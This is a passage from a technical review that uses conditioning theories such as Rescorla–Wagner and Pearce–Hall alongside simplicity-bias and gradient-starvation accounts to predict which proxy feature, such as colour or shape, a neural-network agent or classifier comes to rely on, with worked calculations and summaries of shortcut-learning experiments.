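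| Trials | Redness 0.4 salient, shape 0.1 | Redness 0.1 salient, shape 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | redness 0.70, shape 0.23 | redness 0.19, shape 0.80 |
| 100 | redness 0.52, shape 0.43 | redness 0.14, shape 0.86 |
| 500 | redness 0.12, shape 0.87 | redness 0.03, shape 0.97 |
| 1,000 | redness 0.02, shape 0.98 | redness 0.00, shape 1.00 |

When redness is more salient, it dominates until about trial 123. An agent already fully trained to follow redness would switch away from it at about trial 178. Without that prior training, an agent switches at about trial 1,180 if only one trial in a hundred separates the features. In this model, salience can override predictive validity only early in training, though that period may be long when few trials separate the features.

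The same reasoning connects the model to a common measure of validity, the probability of the outcome when a cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent. Pearce and Bouton report that a cue's strength equals this difference after long training. If food follows a tone 80% of the time and arrives 30% of the time without it, the tone ends with a strength of 0.5 and the surroundings, which are always present, end with 0.3.

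All of this assumes that $\beta$ is the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials. Rescorla and Wagner assumed a lower value when the outcome was absent, as Honey and colleagues note. This matters in the relative validity experiment. Suppose the light and the two tones are equally salient. Each trial pairs the light with one of the tones, so the light's strength always equals the sum of the tones' strengths. If $\beta$ is the same on all trials, the light ends at 0.33 whether or not the tones are informative, and its average strength is the same in both groups throughout training. If $\beta$ is twice as large on rewarded trials, the light still ends at 0.33 with informative tones but rises to 0.44 with uninformative ones.

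The model therefore reproduces the rats' and rabbits' behavior only if its two learning rates differ. A network trained to reduce squared error with a single learning rate corresponds to the equal-rate case. If the model describes such a network correctly, the network should not show the relative validity effect in that design, even though animals do. Unequal rates also move the final weights away from the least-squares solution, because they count some errors more heavily than others, but salience still cancels out of the equations for those weights.

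These predictions could fail for an artificial agent. Dawson (2008) showed that a perceptron, a simple one-layer network, can predict different outcomes for conditioning experiments than the Rescorla–Wagner model, although the two are formally equivalent. He attributed this to differences in their algorithms. Larger networks also learn which features to compute from the image, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner model is given its list of cues.

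In the model, each type of trial also occurs at a fixed frequency. According to Pearce and Bouton, researchers turned to experiments with signals partly because an animal that works for its reward controls when the reward comes, which makes each learning episode hard to control. A reinforcement learning agent's behaviour similarly affects what it encounters in training. If it learns to walk only to the nearest red object, it may stop encountering crosses of other colours, which would have provided the evidence to correct it.

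The rule also omits timing. It treats a trial as a single moment, but animals usually learn little or nothing about a cue that begins at the same time as the outcome. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) proposed a rule in which each cue leaves a fading trace, and the learner adjusts the cue's weight according to that trace and the latest change in the learner's own output. Colour and shape appear at the same moment in the maze, so timing shouldn't favour either of them. Timing could matter when one feature appears earlier than another on the way to the reward.

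### Models in which attention changes

In the Rescorla–Wagner model $\alpha$ is a constant. Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that it changes with experience, because animals attend to whichever cue predicts best. In his theory each cue has its own error:

$$\Delta V_A = \alpha_A\,\beta\,(\lambda - V_A).$$

Attention to A rises if A's strength is closer to $\lambda$ than the combined strength of the other cues present is, and otherwise falls. A cue that loses this comparison stops receiving attention, and cues no longer share a limited amount of error.

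In the maze, redness would become stronger than shape on the first trial, attention would shift toward it, and its strength would approach 1 instead of 0.8. Shape would keep the strength it had gained before attention shifted away. That amount depends on how fast attention shifts, but Mackintosh specified only the direction. The simulator by Fixman and colleagues calculates how much attention changes using equations that Le Pelley later added.

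Blocking gives the clearest evidence for a change of this kind. On the Rescorla–Wagner account, rats should learn almost nothing about an added cue on its first joint trial, because the older cue already predicts the outcome. Pearce and Hall describe an experiment by Mackintosh in which rats given a single joint trial learned as much about the added cue as rats without the earlier training did. More joint trials added nothing. Kamin had likewise found that one joint trial helped as much as eight. This pattern fits a learner that needs one trial to discover that the added cue is superfluous.

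Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton tested the idea more directly in 1977. Their rats had four trials in which a light signalled a shock, followed by one or two trials with a tone and the light together. Some rats received an unexpected second shock ten seconds after the first. The extra shock increased learning about the tone on the next trial but not on the trial in which it occurred, as expected if surprise had kept the rats attending to the tone.

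Attention may also spread from individual cues to whole dimensions such as colour. Pearce and Bouton describe experiments in which animals first learned that, for example, red patterns brought food and blue ones did not, whatever the direction of the lines on them. The animals then learned a new problem with new colours and line directions, and they learned it faster if colour was still the relevant dimension. If networks behaved similarly, an agent whose earlier tasks had depended on colour would be more likely to adopt a colour it had never seen as its proxy. The Rescorla–Wagner model has no mechanism for this, because a new colour starts with no associative strength and its own fixed salience.

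John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall reached nearly the opposite conclusion about attention. They had given rats many pairings of a tone with a weak shock and then paired the tone with a stronger shock. According to Mackintosh, the tone's record as a good predictor should have made the new learning fast. The rats learned more slowly than rats that had first learned about a light. Pearce and Hall proposed that animals stop processing a cue once they know what follows it, and resume when they are surprised. Leaving aside the starting value on the first trial, they set a cue's readiness to be learned about at

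$$\alpha_A^{\,n} = \Big|\lambda^{\,n-1} - \sum_j V_j^{\,n-1}\Big|,$$

the size of the prediction error on the previous trial with that cue.

This implies that the rats should learn faster if the experimenter presents the tone on its own a couple of times before introducing the stronger shock, even though those trials seem to teach them that the tone is harmless. Hall and Pearce found that two such presentations removed the slowdown. The model also explains latent inhibition, in which animals are slow to learn about a cue that has often appeared with nothing following it. In the original Rescorla–Wagner equation, such exposure changes nothing, because the cue's associative strength and the outcome are both zero.

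The Pearce–Hall model gives the same four-to-one ratio for redness and shape in the opening maze as the Rescorla–Wagner model if both features start with equal attention, because intensity enters as a separate multiplier. But when the task changes, Mackintosh's model predicts that a feature that has long predicted one reward perfectly should quickly attach to a new reward, while the Pearce–Hall model predicts that it should attach slowly. Pearce and Bouton found evidence for both and thought that several mechanisms probably operate. Le Pelley's hybrid, which Fixman and colleagues also implement, multiplies the two kinds of attention. It can accommodate more results than either theory alone, but it has more parameters to set before it can make predictions.

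### Learning the whole, or choosing at the test

An agent might learn about "red cross" as a unit, with no separate strength for redness or shape. Pearce developed a configural model of this kind in 1987 and 1994. The learner stores each pattern it meets and responds to a new pattern according to how similar it is to the stored ones. If the patterns have $N_P$ and $N_{P'}$ elements and share $N_C$ of them, their similarity is

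$$\frac{N_C^2}{N_P \times N_{P'}}.$$

Suppose redness has four elements and cross shape has one, reflecting their saliences. After full training on red crosses, the predicted response is 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8 to redness alone and 1/(5 × 1) = 0.2 to shape alone. The Rescorla–Wagner model gives the same figures, but here the cues did not compete during learning. The less salient cue gets a weaker response because it resembles the trained pattern less.

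The maze test shows a red diamond and a blue cross rather than redness or shape alone, and each object's new feature makes it less similar to a red cross. If blue has four elements and diamond has one, the similarities are 16/25 = 0.64 for the red diamond and 1/25 = 0.04 for the blue cross. The ratio is sixteen to one instead of four to one, and both responses are weaker than the response to a red cross. An agent that learned this way should prefer redness more strongly than its salience suggests, and should more often fail to approach either object.

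In animals, a single trial with the cues presented together can distinguish the accounts. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts no overshadowing after one trial, because the initial error is the same whether a cue appears alone or with others, so each cue gains as much strength as it would have alone. The configural model predicts overshadowing after one trial, because even one trial stores a compound that differs from its parts. Mackintosh found overshadowing after one trial. Pearce and Hall conceded that neither their own model nor the other formal models they had reviewed could explain this result.

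Redhead and Pearce found further support for the configural model in pigeons. The birds received food after A alone and after B and C together, but not after all three. ABC is more similar to BC (0.67) than to A (0.33), so the configural model predicts that pigeons will find it harder to tell ABC from BC than from A, and they did. A model that simply adds the cues' strengths predicts the reverse. But experiments on how animals respond to new combinations of trained cues have favoured the configural model in some laboratories and summation in others.

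The comparator hypothesis places competition later still, at the time of the test. On this view, the agent learns about redness and shape independently, and a comparison between them determines which one controls its behaviour. The losing cue has been learned but is masked by the stronger one. An experimenter can check this by weakening redness after training and then retesting shape without training it further. The comparator hypothesis predicts that shape will gain more control over behaviour, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model shape would stay at 0.2 however much value redness lost.

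Kaufman and Bolles ran such a test in 1981. They gave rats a noise and a light together as a signal for shock, then presented the light repeatedly without shock. The rats' fear of the noise increased, although they had not heard it since the first stage. Pearce and Bouton give several reasons for caution. Other laboratories have failed to find this effect in animals, and strengthening one cue after training does not weaken the response to the other. Rats might instead revise what they know about an absent cue when a cue that used to accompany it reminds them of it.

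If masking occurs in artificial agents, training away one proxy could reveal another. An agent trained to ignore redness might then show a preference for crosses, or for some feature that nobody had considered. The old preference might also return. Animals that learn in one place that a cue signals food, and in a second place that it no longer does, often respond to the cue again when they return to the first place. The Rescorla–Wagner model does not predict this, because it treats the second phase as erasing what the animal learned in the first.

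### Measuring salience beforehand

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, if two redundant cues start with zero associative strength, the ratio of their learned strengths equals the ratio of their saliences. Some salience ratio will therefore fit any split between them. If a researcher infers that redness was four times as salient as shape because an agent reached the red object in most test mazes, the model has not predicted that result. This objection applies more strongly to the attention models, which have more adjustable parameters.

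The objection is weaker when the same saliences have to explain many results. If redness outweighs cross shape by four to one and cross shape outweighs stripes by two to one, then under the model redness must outweigh stripes by eight to one. With four colours and six shapes, an experimenter could train separate agents on each of the 24 combinations. The ten saliences give only nine independent ratios to fit 24 splits, so the model could easily fail. This tests whether salience is a consistent property of a feature, but it still doesn't predict the first agent's choice.

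A forecast can come from the speed at which fresh copies of the agent learn about each feature separately. If a copy needs $n$ trials to get halfway to full strength, its learning rate is

$$\alpha_i\,\beta = 1 - 2^{-1/n}.$$

A copy that takes 3.1 trials has a rate of 0.2, and one that takes 13.5 trials has a rate of 0.05. The researcher can then predict a split of 0.8 to 0.2 before any agent encounters the two features together.

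Physical measurements cannot replace this step. Pearce and Hall note that the relation between a stimulus's measured intensity and its $\alpha$ depends on the animal's senses. Similarly, the number of red pixels is little help in predicting how fast a particular network learns from them. The copies need the same architecture, starting weights, reward and training algorithm as the agent whose choice is being predicted. If that agent has already learned other tasks, the copies must have learned them too, or the measurement will leave out any effect those tasks had on the agent's attention.

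Behaviour may also be a misleading measure of the learning rate. Pearce and Hall suggest that associative strength may have to pass a threshold before an animal responds, which would make slow learning look even slower. Many reinforcement learning agents explicitly predict future reward, so a researcher can track what an agent has learned about a feature before that learning changes where the agent walks.

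With the saliences fixed in advance, the models can predict different results. Suppose the copy trained on redness alone learns four times as fast as the copy trained on shape alone. The researcher then trains a new agent on both features and measures the reward it predicts for each. Values near 0.8 for redness and 0.2 for shape would favour a shared error, while values near 1 and 0 would suggest that attention had moved to redness, as Mackintosh proposed. Equal values would mean that the speed of learning about each feature alone was the wrong thing to measure.

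## What simplicity-bias and gradient theories predict

An agent might follow redness because "go to red" is a simple rule, rather than because redness is quick to learn about. Deep-learning researchers use the name "simplicity bias" for two ideas about why neural networks prefer simple functions. The first is that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. The second is that a network learns simple or strong features first during training, which slows its learning about the rest. The two ideas usually favour the same feature, but they differ on whether a feature's size matters and whether it matters which feature the agent met first.

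### Simple functions are common

A network's weights determine which function it computes, and many settings of the weights give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often each function appears when the weights are random. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. This allows 128 input combinations and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Some functions recurred many times among ten billion random networks, whereas there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely. A curve that fitted the frequencies well implies that the most common function appears about once in 89 networks, and that the least common is 38 or 39 orders of magnitude rarer.

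The common functions were all simple. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly things can be described:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and $K(f)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of $f$. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. No program can compute this length exactly, so researchers estimate it with a compression algorithm. The bound proves only that a complex function cannot be very likely, not that some functions are more likely than others.

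Suppose that "go to red" takes 20 bits to describe and "go to crosses" takes 25, that $a$ is 1, and that both rules are about as likely as the bound allows. Random weights then produce the red rule about $2^5 = 32$ times as often as the crosses rule.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule to extend this to trained networks. Training to zero error rules out every function that gets an example wrong, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. In the opening maze both rules fit every example, so the odds stay at 32 to 1, and about 97 agents in 100 should follow red. This assumes that, among the functions that fit, training finds each one about as often as random sampling would. Mingard and colleagues checked the assumption on the seven-input problem by training 1,000 networks from different random starts.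 The calculation captured the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions, though they acknowledge that training has biases of its own.

The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so comparing two description lengths is not quite enough. There may be 32 different 25-bit rules that all send the agent to the cross in the test and differ only in untested situations, and together they would be as likely as the red rule. Mingard and colleagues found that in one of their networks, the bias towards simple functions and the greater number of complex ones almost cancelled, so random weights were about as likely to produce a function at one level of complexity as at another. When they made the random weights larger, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network mostly produced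 those.

Under this account, a single training maze in which the red rule fails is enough to eliminate it. If 1% of mazes are of this kind, a training set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a set of 500 has less than a 1% chance. A network could still follow red and memorize the exception, but this makes the rule longer. If each exception takes ten bits, red with one exception takes 30 bits, and the 25-bit shape rule becomes more likely. If the shape rule took 125 bits, the network could memorize ten exceptions before the shape rule became shorter.

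Training order doesn't enter the calculation at all, because the surviving functions depend only on which examples the set contains.

### How one feature starves another

The second idea follows from how networks learn to classify. A typical classifier computes a score and converts it into a probability. Let $m$, the margin, be the score in favour of the right answer. The probability of the right answer and the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy) are

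$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad L = -\log p.$$

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives

$$-\frac{dL}{dm} = 1-p.$$

An example that the network gets confidently wrong contributes a signal close to 1. The signal is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is 0, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8.

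This factor multiplies the update for every feature in the example. Once redness has raised the margin to 4, updates to the weights for shape shrink to 0.018 of their full size, even if the network has learned nothing about shape. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

Their theorem is about how often a feature occurs. Every example of a class contains feature 1, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain feature 2. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable signs. Feature 2 gains strength only on the examples that contain it. Feature 1 gains just as much on those and gains on the others too, where the margin is smaller and the signal therefore stronger. Given a suitable start, feature 2 never contributes more than $\lambda$ times as much to the score as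 feature 1. If training stops once the network assigns every example a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its confidence in an example with only feature 2 is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)^{-\lambda}}.$$

When confidence in training is 99.99%, the limit is 72% for a feature found in 10% of the examples and 52%, hardly better than guessing, for a feature found in 1%.

When both features are in every example, as in the maze, $\lambda$ is 1 and the theorem sets no useful limit. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, cover a case in which the features differ in strength instead. They treat a very wide network as linear in its weights, with two classes and two features whose learning is coupled. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

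$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

Making the strong feature stronger thus reduces what the network learns about the weak one. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane, which they moved slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them. Before the move, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. After it, the network used only the horizontal one, and neither longer training nor a different optimizer or architecture changed this.

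The experiments on images show the expected outcome but not its cause. Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. The network classified new altered photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness, the most frequent feature, had starved all the others. But a brightness rule is also far simpler than any rule about whiskers and ears, so we would expect the same result from counting functions.

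A test on coloured digits has a different problem, which is that colour predicted the label better than shape did. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to sort digits into low and high when the digit's colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of cases. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. When the test reversed the colours, accuracy was 23.7%. Starvation could explain this, but so could a plain preference for the better predictor. A second result is more informative. When they penalized large scores, which their theory implies should uncouple the features, accuracy on the reversed colours rose to 68.4%. The network still used colour, but less strongly, so shape could override it.

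### Logistic error and prediction error

Starvation closely resembles the shared error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In both, learning depends on the combined prediction of all the cues present, so a cue that is learned quickly leaves less error for a slower one to learn from. The simplest way to compare them is to replace the bracket in that rule with $1-p$ and keep the earlier saliences of 0.4 for redness and 0.1 for shape, and $\beta$ at 0.5.

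On the first trial the signal is 0.5, so redness gains 0.1 and shape gains 0.025. The signal shrinks on later trials but is the same for both features, so redness always gains four times as much as shape. After about 230 trials the margin is 4, with 3.2 from redness and 0.8 from shape. Shape trained alone would have reached 2.3 in the same number of trials. This is overshadowing, and conditioning theory gives the same four-to-one split, so an experiment that measures only the split can't distinguish the two rules.

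The Rescorla–Wagner model and logistic loss give different predictions for longer training, because the error signal under logistic loss never reaches zero. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the weight on shape stays at 0.2 once the error reaches zero. Under logistic loss, the weights on both features keep growing, though slowly. After about 12,000 trials in total, the margin has doubled from 4 to 8 and the weight on shape has risen from 0.8 to 1.6.

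This changes what happens to blocking. Suppose cues A and B are equally salient, with $\alpha\beta = 0.2$, and A alone has already reached a margin of 4 when B joins it. After eight joint trials B has a strength of about 0.03, so blocking looks complete. But A and B gain equally on every joint trial, and after about 7,300 trials they stand at 6 and 2. After 22 million they stand at 10 and 6. In the long run B approaches half the total, as it would have without A's head start. This agrees with a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) cites. The theorem says that when a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on logistic loss tends towards a single solution, the one with the largest margin for the size of its weights. Training history therefore has no permanent effect in the linear case,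 although its effect may outlast any realistic training run.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule and gradient descent on logistic loss can also update in opposite directions. Suppose an agent has learned separately, to full strength, that redness and a cross shape each predict reward, and is then rewarded for a red cross. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the two features together predict twice the reward that arrives, so the error is negative and both lose strength until their sum matches the reward. Psychologists call this overexpectation. Under logistic loss, both features gain a little strength instead. If each has a margin of 4, the red cross has a margin of 8, and the error signal is tiny but still positive.

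Examples that separate the features produce a large signal under both logistic loss and the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but logistic loss can delay their effect. Suppose training on red crosses has brought the margin to 4, and one maze in a hundred now contains a red object that brings no reward. That maze contributes 0.96 toward lowering the weight on redness. The other 99 contribute only 0.018 each toward raising it, but that adds up to 1.78, so the weight keeps rising for a while. If the margin had been 5, the 99 mazes would have contributed 0.66 in total, and the weight would have started to fall at once. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a fully trained agent makes no error on the ordinary mazes, so the weight starts to fall immediately, however rare the separating mazes are.

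All this depends on the loss. The hinge loss, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analyse, gives a constant signal until the score reaches a target and none afterwards, so a fully trained cue would block a new one permanently. Many reinforcement learning agents use two losses. They learn to predict reward by reducing squared error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. They also learn to assign probabilities to actions, using an update that contains $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen action, multiplied by how much better than expected the outcome was. An earlier cue could therefore block a later one permanently in the agent's reward predictions but only temporarily in its choices.

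Hidden layers make a bigger difference than any of this. For a network with $N$ layers of weights, Tachet des Combes and colleagues find that the score $u$ from an input of size $\lVert x \rVert$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = N\,\lVert x \rVert^{2/N}\,u^{\,2-2/N}\,(1-p).$$

Growth doesn't depend on $u$ in a network with one layer (no hidden layers), but it does with more layers, so a feature that is ahead also accelerates. The original derivation covers one feature at a time. To extend it to two, suppose that redness and shape have sizes of 2 and 1 (saliences of 4 to 1), run through separate parts of the network, share the factor $1-p$ and both start with a score of 0.01. When the total reaches 4, redness leads by about 4 to 1 without hidden layers, 20 to 1 with one hidden layer and 37 to 1 with two. The acceleration also makes chance matter more. With one hidden layer, shape would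 be level with redness at that total if its random starting score were 14 times as large as redness's.

### Rival definitions of "simple"

Gradient starvation needs a strength for each feature, and the function-counting account needs a description length. Researchers have used many other measures of simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, collects several of them:

- the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the classes, which Harshay Shah's team used in their experiments on simplicity bias;
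- how slowly the output varies across inputs (low frequency);
- how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature;
- how well a simple linear probe can read the feature from a network before training, a measure from Hermann and Lampinen;
- how few dimensions of the input the function depends on;
- the length of the shortest description.

Paren thinks these measures will mostly agree, except on specially constructed functions, because each reflects the information needed to describe the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their own measures were correlated but differed in which regularities they captured.

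Parity is one of the functions on which the measures disagree. The answer depends on whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. This rule is short to describe, but changing any one of those positions reverses the answer, so by frequency it is as complex as a function can be. In Paren's version, half of the positions count and the network has to discover which. Identifying them takes about 8 bits when there are ten positions and about 10 bits when there are twelve. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that saw new examples throughout 10,000 training steps learned the rule with ten positions but not with twelve. Two extra bits should make a rule only four times less likely. For functions like this, description length is a poor guide to what a network will learn in a limited time.

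The dimension-counting definition comes with a proof. Morwani and colleagues consider data in which a straight boundary separates the classes along one coordinate, while other coordinates separate them only with a curved or broken boundary. Under some technical conditions, a very wide network with one hidden layer learns to rely on the straight-boundary coordinate alone, no matter how many of the others could also solve the task. But the theorem requires the classes to be at least 2 units apart along that coordinate, and they are at most 1 unit apart along any of the others. The simple feature therefore also has the widest gap, so the result can't show whether the network relies on it because of its simplicity or its gap.

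A newer measure could be more useful for forecasting. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, move in a straight line from one training input to another, record the network's output on the way, and fit it with a sum of standard polynomials. If $c_k$ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree $k$, the effective degree is

$$\sum_k |c_k|\,k,$$

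averaged over many such lines. An output that changes steadily, with $c_1 = 1$, scores 1. One with half its weight on degree 1 and half on degree 5 scores 3. On a standard set of small photographs, the measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tried. They applied it to whole networks and not to competing features. An experimenter could compute it for copies of an agent trained on each feature separately, as with learning speed, and predict that the feature with the lower effective degree wins.

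### Where the bias comes from

The bias towards simple functions also depends on the network's architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of untrained networks' functions by frequency, polynomial degree and compressibility. Networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, almost always produced simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Networks with other units, such as the S-shaped tanh or sine waves, produced more complex functions as their depth or weights increased. Two common components, layer normalization and residual connections, made the functions simpler or kept them simple. Width made no difference. Since none of these networks had been trained, gradient descent cannot be the only source of the bias.

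In the same work, Teney and colleagues tested cue choice directly. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the correct output rose with both the digit and the intensity of the colour. They multiplied the input to every unit by a constant, which sets how complex a function the untrained network tends to produce. With a small constant, trained networks relied on the colour. With a medium one they learned the digit better, and with a large one they got worse at the digit again. The data stayed the same, so no fixed ranking of the two cues could have predicted all the results. Salience in the conditioning models would have to depend on both the cue and the network. However, changing the constant may also change how fast a network learns each cue, so the test doesn't distinguish the counting account from the training account.

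Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an outer training loop to find the unit shapes that gave the best results on held-out data. For image classification, these shapes were very close to those of the units engineers already use. For tables of data and for predicting numbers, the shapes were irregular and favoured more complex functions, and they did better than the standard units. On tasks with a shortcut, different learned units led the network to rely on different features of the image.

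Architectures also differ in how they trade simplicity against reliability. Paren found that transformers coped better than plain networks with unreliable features but had more trouble with complex ones. The networks also differed in size, learning rate and regularization, so architecture may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, a forecast made for one kind of network may not hold for another.

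### Where the theories disagree

The table compares the two deep-learning accounts with the Rescorla–Wagner model. The entries on training order and on copies are derived from the equations; neither paper on gradient starvation tested them. In the function-counting column, "no change" assumes that description length alone determines which proxy is learned. But a large input changes a random network's output more than a small one does, so sampling random networks might reveal an effect of input size that the bound omits.

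Depth is the one row that already has some evidence. In *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai and Jin (2025) report that Hermann and colleagues found a stronger shortcut bias in deeper non-linear networks in controlled experiments. The training account predicts this result, while counting functions gives no reason to expect it in ReLU networks.

| Change | Counting functions | Gradient starvation with logistic loss | Rescorla–Wagner |
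|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge a feature without complicating its rule | No change | The feature gains and its rivals lose | The feature gains; doubling its size quadruples its salience |
| Train one feature first | No effect on the final choice | Strong advantage that fades very slowly | Permanent advantage while the features stay fully redundant |
| Add examples that separate the features | The proxy loses at once, unless memorizing exceptions is cheaper | The proxy loses gradually, and may keep growing at first if the examples are rare | The proxy loses gradually, sooner if the examples are common |
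| Add copies of a feature | Little or no change | The copies together gain a larger share | The copies together gain a larger share, but each holds less |
| Add layers | Little change with ReLUs; weaker preference for simple rules with tanh | The leading feature pulls further ahead | No prediction |

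## Classifiers trained on two competing features

A classifier is easier to study than a maze agent because it gives one answer per input and its answers don't affect what it sees next. An experimenter can fix how well each of two features predicts the label, train a network on both, and test it on inputs where the features disagree. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024, and studies from 2026 have confirmed some of the results and found limits to others.

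### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made inputs of 50 numbers, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five regions of the number line, so separating them took four thresholds. The researchers defined a feature as simpler if it needed fewer thresholds.

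To find out which features a trained network used, researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroyed its relation to the label but left the other features intact. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and even with 249 complex features, a very wide network ignored them. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly.

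That last comparison makes this a case of overshadowing. It is an extreme case because the complex features had no measurable influence, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model the less salient of two redundant cues keeps some strength (0.2 for cross shape in the maze).

Each image in one dataset showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

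Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two predictive inputs. A single threshold separates the classes along the simple input, while the complex input needs two. Training makes the weights on the simple input large and hardly moves the weights on the complex input from their random starting values. According to the paper, this holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the simple input. The theorem by Morwani and colleagues left open whether networks favour a simple feature for its simplicity or for its wide gap, and this result supports the first explanation. A likely mechanism is that the complex input has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so it has almost no overall correlation with the label. Early updates therefore barely change its weights, and by the time the network could use it, learning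 the simple input has removed most of the error.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable. In 10% of examples it carried no information, so the best rule based on it was right 95% of the time. The complex features, now with seven regions each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

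This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks find the shortest description of the data. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the simple rule would get about 500 wrong, and memorizing those exceptions should take far more bits than describing six thresholds. It also conflicts with the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which the more valid cue comes to dominate after long training. Gradient starvation explains it better, because a feature that is slow to emerge may never receive much training signal.

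### Reading the winner off an untrained network

Counting thresholds works only for artificial features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tried a measure that also applies to photographs. They used a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts a feature from the activity in a network's upper layers. Their images showed objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In untrained networks with random weights, the probe predicted colour most accurately, then shape, then texture.

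They then trained networks on images in which two features were fully redundant, so either one gave the label. With colour and shape, colour was much easier to read from the trained network. With shape and texture, shape was easier to read. The order was the same in two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. The probe's scores on the untrained network had therefore predicted the order.

A salience measure of this kind isn't circular, and it takes less compute than training a fresh copy of the network on each feature. However, the test covered only two pairs of features, and the image networks all started from the same weights, so it can't show how often a different random start would have reversed the order. The measure also ranks the features without predicting how much a network will rely on each, and it can't rank two features if the probe decodes both perfectly.

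The outcome in the image experiments was itself a probe score, which measures what a network represents but not what determines its answers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that a late layer may contain readable information that has no effect on the network's output.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen directly measured which feature networks used. Each input had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other 16 a hard feature that required combining bits, as parity does. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched it only slightly more often than chance, the networks relied on the hard one. But they already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard one was still more predictive. A probe on the untrained networks had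 again decoded the easy feature better.

These experiments give little support to the comparator hypothesis, which holds that a learner acquires the losing cue but the stronger cue masks it at test. A probe could read the losing feature from the trained image networks with better than chance accuracy, but it could also read it from untrained networks, and in some layers more accurately. Training had therefore removed some of the information about the losing feature. In the 32-bit task, the hard feature was readable only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Individual bits remained readable with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept some of the information needed to compute the feature but not the feature itself.

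Networks that start with useful features may behave differently. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) examined image networks that had general training before they learned from skewed data. The networks encoded the misleading feature and progressively lost the intended ones, and the last layer played a major role in this forgetting. Earlier layers may keep information that doesn't affect the final answer, which is closer to masking. A direct test would adapt Kaufman and Bolles's rat experiment by training away the winning feature and then checking whether the network uses the losing one.

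### Predictivity against availability

The 2020 experiments changed the kind of feature, and a parity rule differs from a linear one in many ways. Hermann and colleagues wanted to vary availability while leaving the rule the same. They gave each example a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden values, one for a shortcut ($z_s$) and one for the core feature ($z_c$):

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \sigma_{sc} \\ \sigma_{sc} & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

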